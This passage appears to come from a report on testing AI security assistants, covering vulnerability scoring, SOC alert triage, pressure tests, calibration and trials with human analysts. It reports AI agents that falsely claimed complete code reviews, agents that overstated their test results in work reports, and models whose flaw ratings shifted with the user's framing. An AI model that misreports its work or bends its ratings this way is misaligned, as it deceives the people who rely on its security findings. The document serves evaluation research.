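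Most of the 30 prompting setups erred mostly upward, though at least one erred downward about as often. Most of the models tested are old. In a small follow-up on four reports, Claude Opus 5.5 calculated every score correctly but assumed an account takeover that one reporter hadn't claimed, and scored that flaw 6.1. Two published scores for the same flaw were 3.5 and 8.1, so whether the model overrated it depends on which published score is correct.

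In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had models score more than 31,000 short CVE descriptions. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 got about 79% of the individual CVSS answers right, close to the 82% agreement between NVD and VulnCheck described earlier. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight answers right for about 15% of flaws.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* presents ALERT-BENCH, the most realistic of the alert triage benchmarks. The benchmark replays four days of recorded activity on a test network, including an attack. The agent starts with a single alert and must search the logs before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. Every design wrongly closed at least 40.4% of those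 225. The best design still judged about 93% of all alerts correctly, because most were harmless.

The researchers then built a design in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. With the same model, it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. A benchmark score therefore measures the whole agent, not just the model inside it. However, the researchers had studied failures on these alerts before creating the design, so it may do less well on other alerts. The attack alerts also covered a narrow range. All but five came from two kinds of web scanning, and only two from an intruder gaining higher privileges.

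Other tests are smaller or easier. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) introduces SIABench, on which GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts in one set and 34 of 35 in another. The agent receives a selected recording of network traffic, so it doesn't have to decide where to look. GPT-5 caught four of the five real attacks in the second set, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 38% to 96% for its true detection rate. CyberSOCEval covers malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, and ExCyTIn-Bench asks questions that an agent answers from logs, but neither tests the decision to close an alert.

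These benchmarks score verdicts and ratings. They don't measure whether findings given 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time, whether the assistant can apply a particular owner's threat model, or what a person does after reading its message. Siddiq and colleagues called their June 2026 study the first on security calibration, but it covers code that models wrote rather than flaws they reported. A company that wants to measure these things has to run its own tests.

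### Does pressure change the rating?

A pressure test presents the same finding several times and changes only what the user says about themselves. For the crafted file name, one user just asks how serious the flaw is. Another hopes to submit it for a bug bounty, a third is terrified of being hacked, and a fourth has a release in an hour and is sure the flaw is fine. The assistant may comfort the frightened user, but it should give all four the same probability and severity.

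*BASIL* (2025) points out that changing the prompt in such tests may add real evidence. If the frightened user mentions strange logins last night, the assistant can sensibly give a higher probability of an attack. The four messages must therefore contain the same facts about the system. *SyPS* (2026) likewise keeps the situation fixed while varying cues such as distress or a wish for reassurance.

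*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) is a good template, although its subject is statistics. Balani and Panda gave a model four sets of results under four instructions, from neutral to extremely critical, and collected 30 answers for each of the 16 combinations. A second model judged separately whether each answer's conclusion was wrong and whether only its tone had shifted. When told to be brutally critical of a genuine effect, the model reached a wrong conclusion in 97% of answers. With data that had an obvious confounding factor, the same instruction changed the tone in 83% of answers and the conclusion in none.

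A security test should measure changes in tone separately from changes in severity, since a more worried tone is a much smaller fault than a higher severity. It should also record the direction of each change, which may be the opposite of what the prompt encouraged. When Balani and Panda told the model to look hard for positive results in a very small study, all 30 conclusions were wrong, mostly because the model declared too confidently that there was no effect.

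Reassuring messages may impair an assistant's detection of flaws more than alarming ones. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models to judge the same code after different introductions. One warned that a missed flaw could lead to a breach, and another said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly. In C and C++ code, the models detected real flaws about as often after the warning as after a neutral request, but the reassuring message lowered detection by about 25 points on average. False alarms fell by a similar amount, so the models were reporting fewer flaws overall and were no better at telling safe code from unsafe.

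An average can hide such effects. When Shahriar and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that either a senior security engineer or a new junior developer had written the code, its detection rate barely changed. But it missed 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to the senior engineer, and 15 only when it was attributed to the junior developer. A tester should therefore compare answers finding by finding. The tester should also repeat the neutral message, because ratings can vary from run to run without any pressure.

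None of these experiments used a bug bounty. To test whether one affects severity ratings, a developer could give the assistant 50 settled findings, each with and without a possible reward, and calculate the average signed change in the severity it assigns.

### Does it admit a missing fact?

For this test, the developer can reuse the training method described earlier on cases the assistant has never seen. Each case has three versions, two that give opposite answers to the deciding fact and one that leaves it out. The assistant passes if its estimate for the incomplete version lies between its estimates for the other two and it names the missing fact. It should not ask for that fact in the versions that include it.

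In a SOC, the missing fact is often a log entry. One of the ALERT-BENCH designs closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. The alerts with empty searches may have been harder in other ways, so a cleaner test would take attack alerts that the assistant handles correctly, delete the decisive records and run the assistant again. The assistant should then report that it found no records and that this leaves open whether the attack was real.

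### What does it claim after a clean scan?

A tester can plant a few flaws in a large body of code, ask for a complete review, and compare the final report with the record of what the assistant opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent saw nothing from at least one of the files it had to review. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

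The test was lenient because it counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. But Smyth and colleagues chose large, demanding tasks, so the rates probably overstate the problem for small reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for those that had opened every file.

They also checked that the test was fair by confirming that a model given only the relevant files could find each planted defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. A company that plants its own flaws should run the same checks, or it may blame the assistant for missing something nobody could have found.

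The tester should also compare the assistant's claims about its tests with what those tests covered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real service, then reported that the plugin should start normally. Overstated success made up 69% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

One variant adds a false assurance from another tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) told models that an analysis program had found a safety check when there was none. This lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same code. False claims that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Checking each of the tool's claims in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second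 was smaller and could have been chance. If an assistant will read other scanners' results, its tests should include some wrong ones, especially false reports that code passed.

### Asking readers what they understood

An assistant can give a well-calibrated 70% in a message that leaves readers almost certain. To find out, the developer shows the message to people who do the reader's job, takes it away, and asks:

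- How likely is it that this flaw is real?
- How much harm could it do?
- What would you do next, and by when?
- What has the assistant not checked?

The developer compares the answers with the probability the message was meant to convey. If that was 70% and the average answer is 90%, the wording needs work. It also needs work if the answers vary widely, even when their average is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also tend to take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common, so the test should include both common and rare threats.

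Each reader should see one randomly chosen version, which might use a word, a number or both. If answers typically differ from the average by 20 points, about 60 readers per version are enough to detect a ten-point difference between two versions. Developers should test explanation length separately, because adding paragraphs of reasoning may make readers more confident without good reason. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a study in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers whether or not the answers were right.

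Language models and people interpret words such as "very likely" differently, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), so a model's reading of a message may not match a developer's. A model can catch a message that leaves out the version number, but finding out what developers understand requires testing the messages with developers.

### A trial in a working SOC

In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that an assistant's developer could adapt. They worked with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to test a structured way to investigate alerts. Analysts following it asked whether the alert was relevant, looked for related alerts, examined the affected machine, and then looked for evidence that an attack had succeeded.

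Ten newly hired analysts worked in a copy of the SOC's normal environment. Of the 200 alerts, 22 came from recorded malware attacks that the researchers replayed into the system, and 178 came from a customer's network. Each analyst judged 80 alerts, and five of the ten analysts followed the new process. A senior analyst independently supplied the right answers for 50 alerts, including all 22 from the attacks.

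| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments correct | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Attack alerts recognised | 39 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 53 of 56 | 53 of 56 |
| Alerts flagged for a senior colleague | 67 of 400 | 47 of 400 |

The entire improvement came from the attack alerts, so a test without planted attacks would have found no benefit. The analysts' written reasons suggest why the process helped. One analyst who didn't use it dismissed an attack because the connection had only ten data packets. The analyst had applied a 50-packet cut-off that belongs to a different kind of attack.

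The experiment has weaknesses that a new trial should avoid. Kersten and colleagues gave the process to the first five recruits and used the next five for comparison, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The first group also received extra training. The statistical analysis treats the 200 judgments as separate observations, although they came from ten people. If each analyst counts as one observation, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how long the analysts took, and all the planted attacks involved malware.

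In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) fixed the first of these problems in a trial of Microsoft's own product. He randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails. The first group saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top. The second got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI was involved. The third got them in random order. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order.

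The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. Any trial of an assistant should include planted errors, because a good assistant may make too few of its own to show how people respond to them.

Bono concludes that analysts don't need to see the emails the agent classifies as harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. Hiding those emails saves a lot of time, and his headline result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, depends mostly on it. But when the agent wrongly classified malicious emails as harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks, which they would have missed if the system had closed those emails.

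Bono's study tested analysts through a survey rather than in a security operations centre. A company running a live trial has to choose whether to randomise the format by alert or by shift or team. Randomising by alert is efficient and suits questions about speed and clarity, but it can't show whether one format wears analysts out, because every analyst sees both. To measure fatigue, whole shifts or teams have to use one format for weeks, with nights and weekends divided evenly between the formats.

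The planted attacks should be harmless recordings that appear at unannounced times and rarely enough that analysts don't expect them. Analysts should know that such tests take place, and someone outside the shift must be able to step in before an analyst disconnects a real server. Distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 10% one takes about 200 planted attacks in each group, so a SOC that plants two a day would need more than six months. Smaller SOCs could pool their results.

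The trial should measure four things:

- the share of planted attacks that analysts missed
- the time from an alert's arrival to a decision, with harmless and malicious alerts reported separately
- the share of alerts that analysts closed without opening the evidence
- how each of these changed between the first weeks and the last

Change over time is the hardest thing to learn about from existing research. The false alarm experiment described earlier was too short to show it, and Banstola and colleagues, who stayed in one SOC long enough to see habits form, had no comparison group. A rise in alerts closed unread would be a sign that people are losing interest, and it might appear before anyone misses an attack.

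Satisfaction surveys can't replace these measurements. Analysts may like an assistant because it closes most of their alerts, but they can't tell which of those alerts were attacks. Alert counts can also mislead managers. In Kersten's experiment, the analysts without the process escalated 30% fewer alerts but missed three times as many attack alerts.

### Watching it after release

Once the assistant is in use, the company should record whether each finding was accepted as a vulnerability, fixed as an ordinary bug, rejected, or is still pending. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) tracks several such figures for curl, including what share of reports turn out to be vulnerabilities, what share are only bugs, and what share are invented.

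These figures need breaking down by severity and by project. Suppose owners accept 60% of the findings in a new internal tool and 10% of those in a much-reviewed library. If all the findings used to come from the tool and half now come from the library, the overall acceptance rate falls from 60% to 35%, even though the assistant is as good as before on both.

Real drift can come from an updated model, new kinds of code or an owner who changes the rules, as curl did. Rerunning the same set of settled findings after every update helps tell these apart. If results on the fixed set hold steady while live acceptance falls, the cause is probably the new code or the owners' standards. The company should also expect random variation, since a project with 45 findings a month and a true acceptance rate of 11% could easily record 5% one month and 20% the next.

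A developer that withdraws a finding should record why and when. By November, according to VulnCheck, Anthropic had withdrawn 419 of its 37,966 findings, or 1.1%. The label "withdrawn" covers more than false findings, so this figure isn't an error rate. The company should count the findings it withdrew because they were wrong, and note how long each went uncorrected and whether anyone acted on it in the meantime.

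The findings that the assistant suppressed are the easiest to forget, because nobody complains about them. Canale also tried a language model as a filter on the simulated network described earlier. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks detected up to that point from the analysts' queue. Letting the model close an alert only when it was at least 90% confident and rated the risk below 0.9 restored six of 17 lost attacks, but let through 4.6 more false alerts a day.

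The company should have someone review a random sample of the alerts the assistant closed, as described earlier, but this review can fail to detect a low rate of missed attacks. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen closures and finds no attacks, the true share of closures that are missed attack alerts could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 a month for an assistant that closes 10,000 alerts a month. The company should therefore keep planting attacks after the trial ends and check whether the assistant closes the alerts they trigger. It should also decide in advance what to do if the assistant closes one, such as stopping it from closing that type of alert until it passes the offline test again.
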